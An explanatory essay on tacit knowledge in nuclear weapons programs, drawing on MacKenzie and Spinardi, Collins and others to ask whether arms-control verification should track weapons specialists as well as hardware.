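# Tacit Knowledge of Weapons Specialists as a Reason to Verify People

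## What is tacit knowledge, and why might arms inspectors care about it?

Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that people have not written down, and perhaps cannot, and that they pass on by working together. Explicit knowledge consists of words, diagrams, equations or code that anyone can store and copy without the author's help. The distinction comes from the philosophy of science, but it matters in arms control. When a country gives up a weapons program, inspectors can watch crews cut up the machines and ship the materials abroad, but the specialists keep what they learned. Some inspectors and analysts have therefore concluded that verification, the process by which other states check that a country is keeping an agreement, must cover people as well as places and things. Most of the evidence comes from nuclear weapons, but it also bears on the newer question of whether an agreement to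 limit AI chips would require tracking the engineers who know how to make them.

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in Britain who turned to philosophy. Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". The usual example is cycling, which Polanyi had already discussed in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may even have a wrong theory of how she does it. Polanyi accepted that someone could film her and identify some of the movements, but a learner who has practiced each movement separately still has to learn to combine them. Medicine is similar. A textbook lists the symptoms of each disease, but a student who has memorized the list cannot use it until she has practiced on patients under a teacher.

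Polanyi also had a political motive. As Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), Polanyi feared state planning of science and held that no government could possess knowledge this personal. In arms control, the same idea is a cause for concern, because if nobody can confiscate such knowledge, disarming a country may leave it in place.

### A laser and a particle accelerator

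In early 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The equipment cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and many laboratories wanted one. For *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) located seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were building it, and interviewed their members in depth. He then conducted interviews at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

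Collins met nobody who had built the laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though the literature was considerable by then and several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. In four of the twelve transfers that Collins traced, somebody moved for a longer stay. Collins also heard of two cases in which people tried and failed to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built the device.

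The documents did not give the copiers a sense of which details of the electrodes mattered. One source laboratory supplied sound equations for their curved shape, but also gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A laboratory that took this seriously found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British group filed them roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked.

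Some of what the documents left out was secret, because the laboratories were competing. A member of the Canadian group told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Collins also conceded that a new experimental field was probably an unusually favorable case for the thesis. A footnote in the study gives evidence against the thesis. A British defense laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version of the laser, which suggests that good groups can reinvent a device quite fast.

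The early cyclotrons are a similar case on a larger scale. A cyclotron is a particle accelerator that sends charged particles outward in a spiral, and Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley built the first ones around 1930. The group published freely, yet Berkeley Lab's *The Headmaster and His School* records that almost every cyclotron laboratory in existence in 1939 had a direct tie to Berkeley. Lawrence's student Stanley Livingston built machines at Cornell and MIT. British visitors went home and built them in Cambridge, Liverpool and Birmingham. Japanese physicists copied every detail they had seen, including the stopgaps, as one would expect of people who could not tell which parts were essential. The historians Heilbron and Seidel, quoted in Berkeley Lab's *The First Successful Cyclotron* (2001), reckoned that a week's work on a Berkeley machine was worth six months with its blueprints.

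Cyclotron builders' ties to Berkeley do not prove that they needed its help, because anyone who wanted a cyclotron in the 1930s had good reason to visit the people with the biggest one. The nearest thing to a controlled trial is the case of the French physicist Frédéric Joliot, who tried to build one in Paris without help, got the magnet design wrong, and had to turn to Berkeley. This is only one case, and the mistake delayed Joliot's cyclotron but did not prevent him from building it.

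### How the skill moves, fades and ends up in machines

Tacit knowledge moves with people, and even then it can move slowly. For about 20 years, physicists at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time, but laboratories in the United States, Australia and Scotland could not reproduce the figure. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows a Glasgow team that spent a week in Moscow in 1998 and then hosted a Russian physicist in its own laboratory for a week. The measurement still failed, partly because a crystal the Russian left behind turned out to be a poor one. It worked in June 1999, when the same physicist returned and the group spent 90 hours working together in a week. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford without a Russian present.

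Collins lists several reasons why a visit can convey what a document cannot. Sometimes the host has kept a trick secret, or a journal had no space for it. Sometimes the host does not realize that the visitor needs to be told something. Some things can only be conveyed by pointing at them. Some habits matter although neither person knows it, and the visitor picks them up by imitation. And some abilities, like speaking grammatically, nobody can yet fully explain. These differences matter for inspection because a weapons program that expects to close can record its withheld tricks in a hidden file, but not the habits that nobody has noticed.

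Skills also decay when nobody practices them. Libraries can preserve explicit knowledge more or less indefinitely, but a craft dies out if its last practitioners train no successors. In a chapter of *Knowing Machines* written with Graham Spinardi, MacKenzie explains that anyone who revives such a craft has no sufficient set of instructions to copy. Modern archaeologists have taught themselves to chip flint tools, but they still cannot be sure that they do it as Stone Age people did. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts this erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that make disarmament hard to reverse.

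Some of the skill can also be built into equipment. The standard example is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying a chosen stretch of DNA many times. Dennis writes that in PCR's early days, a laboratory would have one technician with "golden hands" who could get the reaction to work. The method later became standard and manufacturers packaged it, so a newcomer today needs training on the machine but doesn't need to know the inventor. Sociologists use the term "black-boxing" for building a skill into a machine or program that others can buy and use without having the skill.

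Black-boxing PCR removed the need for exceptional manual skill, but people still need to be competent to use it. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* describes amateur groups in London and Manchester that struggled with the method, partly because they made errors in measuring small volumes of liquid. Arms-control officials and scholars disagree about how much skill such packaging can replace. The secretariat of the Biological Weapons Convention suggested that kits let less skilled people do work that once took significant training. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* replies that a kit cannot replace what people learn by trial and error or from a master.

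### What inspectors check

Verification normally begins with a state declaring its sites, equipment and stocks of material. Inspectors then visit to check that the declaration is true and complete. At nuclear sites, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, measures material, uses seals and cameras to monitor what it has counted, and takes swabs that can detect traces of undeclared work. Where an agreement requires a state to destroy something, inspectors watch the destruction or examine the remains.

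Inspectors treat people mainly as sources of information. They may interview an engineer, for example, to find out about a building or a missing machine. Personnel verification goes further by treating the specialists as part of what the agreement covers. Inspectors list them, confirm where they now work, and interview them about what they are doing. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, proposed a modest step in this direction. States would tell the IAEA who is going where to work or train, and what scientific collaborations they have under way. Carrigan's reason was that people with the right knowledge can make more material even if the world cuts off every outside supply.

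Carrigan and Dennis were both writing mainly about countries acquiring nuclear weapons for the first time. Reconstitution, which means rebuilding a program that was dismantled, destroyed or abandoned, is a different problem because the people involved have done some or all of the work before. They start with skills that a newcomer would have to acquire.

Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon, and producing it is a large industrial job. In an implosion weapon, conventional explosives squeeze a core of this material until it is dense enough for the chain reaction to grow. A weapons program therefore needs skilled people to make the material and, for the most part, different skilled people to make the weapon.

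### The argument in steps

The case for verifying people then runs as follows.

1. Building the weapon needs skill that is not on paper.
2. The skill survives when the hardware is destroyed, because the specialists still have it.
3. The time needed to rebuild therefore depends on who remains.
4. Verification limited to hardware therefore misses the main asset.

The claim about unwritten skill is the easiest to test. It is supported when a capable team with good documents fails or has to repeat the trial and error of the people who wrote them, and weakened when a team with only documents finishes about as fast as a team with veterans. The laser and cyclotron cases support the claim, but neither device is a bomb, so MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed weapons designers to find out whether it also holds for bombs.

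How much of the skill stays unwritten also matters. Carrigan describes Iranian engineers who had everything they needed to make centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but saw many of them fly apart. Technicians had been assembling the parts with bare hands, and traces of sweat and skin unbalanced the rotors. Carrigan offers this as proof that tacit knowledge is important, and it does show that the documents were incomplete. But the engineers worked out the cause themselves, which probably took some weeks, and a manual can now cover the problem in one line telling technicians to wear fabric gloves. If most of the unwritten skill in a weapons program is like this, veterans save their country a series of short delays, but they save it years if most of the skill is like the judgment of a good diagnostician.

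Specialists obviously outlive their equipment unless an attack kills them too, but it is an open question whether they stay skilled and available. If veterans returned to weapons work after a long break and made few mistakes, that would be good evidence that they do. Retirement, emigration and forgetting would count against it, as would the breakup of teams in which no single person knew the whole process. Unpracticed skills tend to decay, yet the argument requires skills that are too tacit to store in a file and that still last through years of other work. Such skills may well exist (people do not forget how to ride a bicycle), but showing that a skill is tacit does not show that it lasts.

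The ideal evidence would compare how long programs took to rebuild after losing their hardware but keeping their cadre, the group of experienced specialists still available to the state, with how long they took after losing only the cadre. Real cases don't fit this comparison neatly, but Iraq comes close to the first kind, because its nuclear scientists stayed on after inspectors had dismantled the program. Dennis expects a lack of tacit knowledge to slow a program but not stop it, with more early failures, higher costs and a longer wait.

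Keeping skilled specialists may not shorten a weapons program, even if they speed up their own part of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state needs five years to produce its fissile material and, at the same time, two years to relearn weapon design. Keeping all its old designers would save no time, because the material would still take five years. Keeping the veterans of its enrichment plant would save two years if they cut production to three. Evidence that "the scientists remained" is therefore of little use unless we also know which scientists stayed and which task was slowest.

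The conclusion about the main asset is the most ambitious of the four claims, and MacKenzie, one of the sources most sympathetic to tacit knowledge, gives a reason to doubt it. MacKenzie describes control over fissile material as the most prominent barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons up to that time. Specialists cannot build a bomb without that material, and inspectors can look for the plants that make it. Black-boxing weakens the conclusion further, because skill built into a machine becomes hardware that inspectors can count. The best evidence for the conclusion would be a state that kept its experts together and got far with rebuilding before any site, purchase or shipment revealed the effort. If attempts to rebuild have usually shown up first in buildings and equipment, inspectors who watched only the hardware were right to do so.

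## Were documents ever enough to build a nuclear weapon?

Secrecy makes it hard to find out how much weapons designers can learn from documents. The fullest attempt is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995), by two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh. It challenges the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. The Harvard Nuclear Study Group, for example, had compared their discovery to the discovery of fire, which people cannot undo.

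If documents contain everything a designer needs, the saying that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented is right. The US government published a history of its bomb project in 1945, and undergraduates at Princeton and MIT have since reportedly drafted roughly feasible designs from unclassified papers. But if designers also depend on tacit knowledge, that knowledge could die out like any other craft if nobody practiced it for long enough, perhaps two generations, and a country that wanted the bomb back would have to reinvent much of it. MacKenzie and Spinardi call this loss uninvention.

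They looked for evidence in the wartime project that built the first bombs, in interviews with people who designed American weapons during the Cold War, and in histories of later programs.

### Los Alamos

In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave five lectures explaining the basic idea of the atomic bomb to the first recruits at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first ones. The physicists still had measurements to make, but they knew enough to predict roughly how destructive the weapon would be. Some leading physicists had expected the remaining work to be easy. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought the only real difficulty was producing the plutonium. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, guessed in 1942 that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could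 solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory included 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries.

Less than three years later, Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some were there because the project's leaders had decided to purify plutonium on site, but many were working on practical problems that the physicists had underestimated. One type of bomb used a gun to fire one piece of fissile material into another, and the scientists had assumed that the military could supply the gun. No existing gun met the requirements for speed, size and weight, so the laboratory did most of the design and testing itself. The staff also had to learn to refine and shape unfamiliar metals. An entomologist and several other biologists joined because they were good at handling tiny samples, a skill the laboratory needed because there was very little plutonium to study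 at first. The implosion bomb required more precise explosives than any earlier military or civilian use. In 18 months the laboratory obtained more than 20,000 explosive castings for trials and rejected many more.

The physicists could not go straight from Serber's lectures to a bomb, but what they lacked may not have been tacit knowledge. In 1944 they found that plutonium from the new reactors behaved differently from the small early samples, and that the gun design would not work with it. The setback was so serious that colleagues had to persuade Oppenheimer not to resign. Yet what they had been missing was a measurement, which anyone who came later could have read in one sentence.

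The switch to implosion is better evidence. It raised problems about how matter flows under a violent shock, which most of the physicists had not worked on. They were perhaps the most talented group ever assembled, but according to an official history their early work was "too formal and mathematical". Most of the simple intuitions that gave them a physical understanding came from discussions with Geoffrey Taylor, an experienced British specialist in fluid flow. These discussions were much more like the visits through which laboratories learned to build the TEA laser.

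MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the physicists may mainly have lacked explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy and engineering. They think the historical record counts against this, but only tentatively, because the historians who studied Los Alamos did not focus on the question.

Los Alamos also shows what a team can do without veterans. As Dennis points out, nobody there had built a bomb before, but they had experience in neighboring fields. Many of the experimental physicists, for example, had been amateur radio operators, so they knew how to solder, read a circuit diagram and diagnose a faulty vacuum tube. With that background and enormous resources, the United States built a bomb in about three years. Experienced specialists may save a country time, but a country that is rich and determined enough can start without them.

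### Designers and their computer programs

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current or retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, most of them at Los Alamos or Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. They asked for no classified information. The interviews covered how designers work and what they rely on, not the features of particular weapons.

By the late 1980s designers relied heavily on computer programs, which they call codes, to simulate nuclear explosions. A modern code had between 100,000 and a million lines, and the laboratories had the fastest computers in the world. These designers should have been the most likely to succeed in making their knowledge explicit, but they said they had not. They could not write down all the relevant equations, let alone solve them, and one designer estimated that the codes covered 95 percent of the physical phenomena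 at best and sometimes only 50 percent.

Designers made up the difference with nuclear tests. They adjusted their codes to reproduce the results of earlier tests, and did not use a new code until it could. Between 10 and 30 percent of American tests were experiments to check theories or codes rather than to try out new weapons. Even so, designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25 percent of it. Sometimes nobody could explain why a weapon's yield fell well short of the prediction, or why a code's prediction was correct.

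The rest was what the designers called judgment, a feel for what will work, which parts of a code to trust, and how much it matters that a weapon is cold, old, or built slightly differently from the last one. A newcomer with a good physics background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. New designers learned by working alongside senior ones, who reviewed their calculations. Competition was severe, and one designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a nuclear test. Some of the judgment therefore belonged to the group, so a designer who left would not have taken all of it.

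One designer tried to put all of this into a classified textbook and could not do it. "It's too dynamic," he told the interviewers. His failure is the most direct evidence in the study, because he was an expert with access to everything and was trying to make the tacit knowledge explicit. But it was one attempt by one person, and his explanation is ambiguous. He may have meant that nobody could put the knowledge into words, or only that it changed too quickly for a book to keep up. If he meant the latter, the book might still have been very useful to somebody trying to rebuild an old weapon.

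The factories had similar difficulties. When a part arrived with a nick or a scratch, the production plant asked the designers whether it mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system. Engineers had tried several instruments for one cleaning process and found none as good as the human eye. Livermore told Congress in a 1987 report that documentation had "never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication".

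The designers' claims about tacit knowledge are open to suspicion because the laboratories were fighting a proposed ban on nuclear testing, and the 1987 report was part of that effort. A designer who says that computers cannot replace judgment, and that only testing can develop it, is also defending a job. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this objection themselves and give two replies. The minority of laboratory staff who favored a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered. The computer specialists had an interest in saying that the codes were enough, but they did not argue this, and some of them gave good reasons for thinking the codes were not enough.

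The replies are reasonable, but the interviews were not a representative survey. The researchers found interviewees by asking contacts to suggest others, which favored senior figures, and they could not put the same questions to everyone. There was also more disagreement over judgment than the replies suggest. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, senior managers at both laboratories say that the reliability of the American arsenal ultimately depends on expert judgment. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, and Richard Garwin, a longtime consultant to the weapons programs, have contested this. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite Kidder, among others, in support of the point that supporters of a ban accept the role of tacit knowledge.

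These positions may be compatible. It may take a great deal of judgment to design a new weapon and much less to keep making one that has already worked. The difference matters for reconstitution because a disarmed state could go back to a design it had tested, and would not need its designers to be inventive.

The interviewees' narrow experience is probably a more serious limitation than their motives. Nearly all of them had spent their careers on compact, highly efficient weapons, in which a small deviation can cause failure. Everyone agreed that such designs call for experienced judgment, but one interviewee said that much of the physics of larger, more basic weapons is "quite forgiving". MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the testimony may not apply to simple weapons, which a state starting or restarting a program would be most likely to build. The history of how the bomb spread is more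 informative about those weapons.

### Livermore

If documents are not enough, a new team with good plans and enough fissile material should still need to repeat much of the original work, and its weapon may differ slightly from the original. MacKenzie and Spinardi first test these predictions on an American laboratory other than Los Alamos.

According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's own history, the laboratory opened in September 1952 with a staff of 75 and had 1,000 a year later. Few of them had designed a nuclear weapon before. Those with the right clearance could consult diagrams and data from Los Alamos, but the two laboratories were on bad terms, and working together in person was not always easy.

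Livermore's first two tests, on March 31 and April 11, 1953, both failed. The first left more than half of the device's steel tower standing. The laboratory's first hydrogen bomb test, in April 1954, was meant to produce a megaton but produced about a tenth of that. Livermore's first successful test was in March 1955.

Dennis considers the case an excellent example of how hard it is to make a weapon without tacit knowledge, even with full access to the documents. But the documents described Los Alamos's bombs, and Livermore was trying to build something else. Its founders wanted a "new ideas" laboratory, and its first test used a new kind of fission device. Dennis mentions this, and MacKenzie and Spinardi partly attribute the failures to the decision not to copy Los Alamos. *Warhead politics*, an MIT thesis on the two laboratories, describes how they continued to follow different strategies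 although their missions were essentially identical.

Experienced designers might have failed with those devices too, so the tests are weak evidence about whether Livermore could have built a Los Alamos bomb from the files. Livermore is still the best case for separating the time needed to design a weapon from the time needed to produce its material. It could draw on the national stock of fissile material, so its two and a half years to a first success did not include time spent producing any.

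### The countries that followed

Every other program had to make its own fissile material while it worked on the weapon. The dates below come from MacKenzie and Spinardi, and some are approximate.

| Program | Start | First atomic test | Years taken | What the designers had from an earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | Nothing |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed description from a spy |
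| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Los Alamos veterans and a manual written from memory |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known help with design |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | Soviet training and some fragments of data |
| Pakistan | about 1974 | None by 1995 | Unclear | Reportedly, a tested Chinese design |

The spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who went to Los Alamos with the British mission and worked on the implosion bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi (1995) recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that in June 1945 Fuchs gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, had already begun his own design but decided it would be safer to copy the American one. No member of the Soviet team had worked at Los Alamos, so this was very nearly a test of whether documents alone were enough.

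The Soviet Union took four years to build a nuclear weapon, even with Stalin's full support. When Khariton requested 70 people for the new design laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many, and he eventually needed many times that number. Most of the trouble was in engineering. The scientists had little idea how to organize mass production, and in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer came in to run the engineering work. By Khariton's account, Fuchs's information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work", and the team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

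Khariton had some reason to credit Soviet scientists and not a spy, and anyone who receives stolen plans would want to check them anyway. The information certainly saved some effort, because the Soviets did not have to pursue as many approaches in parallel as the Americans had, and could concentrate on plutonium at first without an equally urgent program to enrich uranium. The finished device was also "very close" to the American one, with only minor differences, so this case gives little support to the prediction that copies will differ from the original.

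Britain is the most interesting case for verifying people because it is the only one in the table that had veterans. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles. They had to leave their written records behind when they went home, but together they wrote a working manual from memory, which they hoped would spare them "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs, whose spying had not yet been discovered, was especially helpful because it had given him an excellent memory of the laboratory's work, and he had also removed some papers.

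The manual saved them little work. The veterans could list the parts of the bomb and explain how it worked, but they often did not know how Los Alamos had made the parts. Only about twenty of them had worked there, in a laboratory of thousands, and nobody had been involved in everything. Their knowledge of how to work with plutonium was "sketchy". They felt confident about explosives but still had many practical problems with them. They never learned to cast some components to exactly the right shape, and trials did not reassure them that the errors were small enough until the summer of 1952. An early plan had provided for fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons combined, but by 1952 the weapons work alone employed more than 1,000, not counting industrial workers.

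The British bomb also differed from the American one. The British changed the design in 1950, largely because they thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete weapon on board and wanted the crew to finish assembling it in flight. The change doesn't show that they were unable to follow the original plans, so it is weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than it may seem.

Britain took five years even with veterans of the American project, while the Soviet Union took four with documents alone. France also took five years, apparently with neither. Some French physicists had taken part in that project, but they had worked on fissile material, and MacKenzie and Spinardi found no sign that France copied anyone's design. They have good explanations for Britain's slow pace. Other parts of the government would not release skilled staff, and the country had less to spend on producing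 fissile material. If those were the causes, money and staffing decided the date of the British test, and the veterans' experience did not change it much. In that case, Britain resembled the hypothetical state whose designers know their job but still have to wait for the material.

China got less help with the weapon itself than it had expected. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised to supply a prototype bomb, but it later broke the promise. The Soviet weapons designers who came to advise said so little that their Chinese colleagues remembered them as "mute monks". When the advisers left in 1960, two of them left behind shredded papers that the Chinese could still read and use. The Soviets gave more help in other areas, supplying a reactor and plans for a uranium plant and training thousands of nuclear engineers. The whole effort took about nine years and several hundred thousand people, including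 tens of thousands of peasants who learned to prospect for uranium and refine it. Much of that time must therefore have gone into producing the material.

US officials have said that China gave Pakistan detailed plans for a bomb it had tested in 1966, and that Pakistan still took several years to master the technology. One of them reportedly remarked that a cookbook does not guarantee a good cake on the first try. Dennis cites later press reports that China also gave Pakistan enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, and thinks this did little to speed up the program. If both accounts are true, Pakistan needed years even with a tested design and the uranium, which would be the best evidence from any of these cases that documents were not enough. But one of MacKenzie and Spinardi's sources doubted the account of the design, and they could not settle the matter. It is also unclear whether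 Chinese specialists helped in person.

### How much the histories can prove

As far as anyone knows, all of the overseas programs succeeded in their first tests. If designers badly needed a skill they could get only from people in another country, some first tests should have failed. MacKenzie and Spinardi call this, on the face of it, evidence against a strong version of their thesis.

The article offers a possible answer elsewhere. Fissile material has usually cost far more than weapons design, so programs had no reason to economize on design, and designers did everything they could to make the first explosion succeed. On this account, newcomers made up for their inexperience with years of trials before they risked any fissile material. They also typically had some failures later. This seems plausible, but it suggests that a determined team can acquire tacit knowledge for itself through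 years of trial and error.

These cases don't show how much a lack of experienced designers slowed a program. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that nobody can separate the time a country spent designing the weapon from the time it spent making the material. The programs also differed in urgency, money and equipment. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore draw no conclusion of the form "it takes so many months or years to design a nuclear weapon". They note that every later program seems to have taken longer than the first, and that the well-documented ones all struggled with many practical problems. One would expect this if documents saved less work than people imagine, but also if most of these countries were poorer than the United States and slower to produce plutonium or uranium.

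Hydrogen bombs follow a different pattern. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb, while the Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three. France took eight, however, and specialists disagree about whether the first Soviet and British devices were true hydrogen bombs. The designers were also more confident that explicit knowledge was enough for the part that turns an atomic bomb into a hydrogen bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that tacit knowledge may matter more for a country's first bomb than for the steps after it. But some of the American delay came from political opposition to the hydrogen bomb and from scientists' doubts about whether the early designs could work.

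Later programs also had the great advantage of knowing that a bomb could be built. Before 1945, the German and Soviet governments were not convinced that a bomb was feasible enough to justify an American-sized effort. After Hiroshima, Stalin turned a modest research project into a top priority. Many people in France thought that only a superpower could build a bomb, until Britain did so in 1952. A country that had disarmed would still know that a bomb was possible, even after all its designers had died.

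The skills also exist outside old weapons programs. Civilian nuclear power workers learn to handle fissile material and to predict how neutrons behave in it, and some military and commercial engineers know how to shape explosions. MacKenzie and Spinardi add that they cannot rule out a shortcut to a crude weapon, but they use Iraq to argue that purchased equipment does not remove the need for skill. They still conclude that tacit knowledge has played an important role in nuclear weapons design, and that none of the objections is decisive.

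Nobody seems to have gone quickly from a set of plans to a working bomb, which supports the claim that building one takes skill that is not on paper. But the histories leave open how much time a state would save by keeping its old specialists. Of the countries whose programs are well documented, all except Britain built a bomb without much personal contact with an earlier design team, and Britain was no faster than France. None of these countries was rebuilding a program it had given up.

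### What should states do about it?

MacKenzie and Spinardi were interested in making disarmament last. They compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down and can make an unstable situation a little more stable. After a long enough break, even a country with detailed records would find it hard to rebuild its arsenal, especially if it had to produce fissile material again. In a world of open borders and capable intelligence agencies, other states might well notice before it finished. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that US intelligence followed even South Africa's small secret program in reasonable detail.

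They did not think that the loss of skill would be enough by itself. They wanted states to consider tacit knowledge, control over fissile material, and what governments believe is in their interest together. They thought policy had concentrated on the material, perhaps because it is a physical thing. To explain why interests matter, they quote the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who said that nuclear weapons will keep spreading unless nations become convinced that they are safer without them. Ritchie later developed a similar idea, describing irreversible disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs about what the weapons mean.

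MacKenzie and Spinardi's plan works only once the people who know how to build a bomb have died or retired without training successors. Other people have proposed verifying these specialists in the meantime, though MacKenzie and Spinardi did not.

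## Who holds weapons knowledge, and how fast does it fade?

Verifying the people behind a weapons program would require a list of names and some idea of how long to keep it. The list would probably be short, judging by American designers' own estimates. One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another counted about forty at Livermore and thirty at Los Alamos, and called them the "only ones who understand nuclear explosions". By 1994 both would probably have given much lower figures.

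The two estimates for the late 1980s differ by about twenty, perhaps because people disagree about who counts as a good designer. Either list would fit on one page and would change slowly, since a new designer took up to ten years to train fully. If these people held the whole capability, a small team of inspectors could interview all of them each year.

### More than the designers

In 2007 Benjamin Sims, a sociologist who works at Los Alamos, argued that MacKenzie and Spinardi had given the designers too much credit. Designers depend on code developers, who write the simulation programs, and on engineers, who turn a physics design into an object that fits inside a missile. Experimentalists run the trials and interpret the measurements, and production staff make the parts. Each group has its own skills, and the groups have also learned how to work with one another over years of joint projects,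 which Sims calls "transactional knowledge".

When factories referred scratched parts to Livermore, for example, the machinist had to recognize which scratches were worth asking about, and the designer had to judge from a description whether the part would still work. The machinist didn't need to understand the chain reaction, nor did the designer need to be able to run a lathe, but each would have been less useful working with someone they didn't know.

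Much of the evidence in the original study supports Sims. Livermore told Congress in 1987 that workers in the plants "learn how to bridge the gaps in specifications". One interviewee recalled that the designers of the early bombs' circuits almost had to be present when others assembled them. MacKenzie and Spinardi also described the first bombs as products of a complex organization rather than of individuals, so Sims disagrees with them more about emphasis than about facts. Their choice of interviewees may explain their emphasis. Their appendix lists laboratory staff and nobody from a production plant, and designers who are asked who understands nuclear weapons will naturally think of other designers.

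Nuclear testing needed an even wider range of people. Ritchie cites Geoffrey Steeves of the US Air Force, who counted 15 specialties that must work together in an underground test, including drilling, nuclear chemistry, and sealing the shaft to contain the explosion. Even a crude bomb might need a mixed team. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that anyone who obtained the fissile material could build one with readily available equipment. But he later co-authored a more cautious analysis, which concluded that the builders would need experts in several fields, including metallurgy, explosives, electrical circuits and neutron behavior.

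Counting everyone who works in the weapons complex would also give too high a number. About 59,000 contractor employees work at the eight American sites, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The UK government's *A National Endeavour* reports more than 47,000 British defense nuclear jobs and projects 65,000 by 2030. The British total includes submarine building, and many of the workers are welders, electricians and mechanical fitters. Most of these people could leave for a shipyard or a power station without taking irreplaceable knowledge with them. The number of people a state could not easily replace must be between fifty and 59,000, depending on what the state wants to build. A country making a few simple bombs of one type needs fewer groups, and fewer people in each, than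 a country maintaining several kinds of advanced warhead.

If Sims is right, a list of top scientists would miss much of the capability. An inspector could confirm every year that the fifty best designers were teaching at universities, while a few hundred engineers, explosives specialists and machinists stayed together at a factory that made something else. The second group would probably be more worrying, because it might be able to make an old weapon again even though it could not design an advanced one from scratch.

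Unlike individual skill, transactional knowledge exists only between people who work together. A government can therefore destroy most of it by closing the laboratory and scattering the staff, even if they all stay in the country and remember everything. Inspectors who only counted living specialists would then overestimate what the state could do. They would learn more by finding out which specialists still work together.

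### How long is two generations?

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought uninvention might take two generations, but they could not measure this because no country with a large arsenal has given up weapons work for nearly that long. The figure could mean two working lifetimes. Everyone who has designed a weapon would retire within the first, and the people they might have advised would be gone by the end of the second. If a working lifetime is about forty years, the knowledge would take about eighty years to be lost.

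The best-known case of trouble after a break followed a much shorter one, the voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests that the United States began in 1958 and kept for three years. Older designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their laboratories came to use and trust computer programs more during this time, especially after some senior staff left. "People start[ed] to believe the codes are absolutely true," said one. Some weapons contained tritium, a form of hydrogen that strengthens the explosion but decays radioactively within years. After testing resumed, an underground test showed that designers had badly underestimated the effects of this decay. The result ended their confidence in the programs and cast doubt on many of the weapons in the arsenal.

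The three-year testing moratorium is better evidence of misplaced confidence than of lost skill. Three years is too short for physicists to forget how to design a bomb, and there is no sign that they did. They had made a mistake about aging that they could not discover without tests. The moratorium still matters for reconstitution, because veterans who return after a long break, and their government, may overestimate how much the veterans remember.

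Designers at Los Alamos had the same fear when testing stopped again. In 1993 the laboratory brought together 22 leading current and retired staff to discuss its future. One predicted "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons", especially their own designs. One contribution suggested that if the laboratories could not test, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify weapons. The record of the meeting contains no objection. The participants had an interest in testing, but the suggestion is hard to see as a way of protecting their jobs.

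Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied Livermore, has described three generations of American designers. The founders invented the field during and soon after the war, and learned by trying out new designs in frequent tests. Their successors joined established laboratories and served long apprenticeships, mostly refining existing types of weapon. The youngest arrived around the time testing ended, and have had to learn from simulations, old data and older colleagues. Gusterson believes designers are putting more and more effort into smaller refinements.

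The youngest designers may still be able to do their job. Gusterson's essay for the Institute for Advanced Study also covers the dissent of Livermore physicist Ray Kidder, who thought the laboratories could keep the arsenal reliable without tests by rebuilding weapons as they were and relying on the judgment of experienced designers. But this experience is running out. Someone who joined a laboratory at 27 and finished ten years of training just as testing stopped in 1992 turned 71 in 2026.

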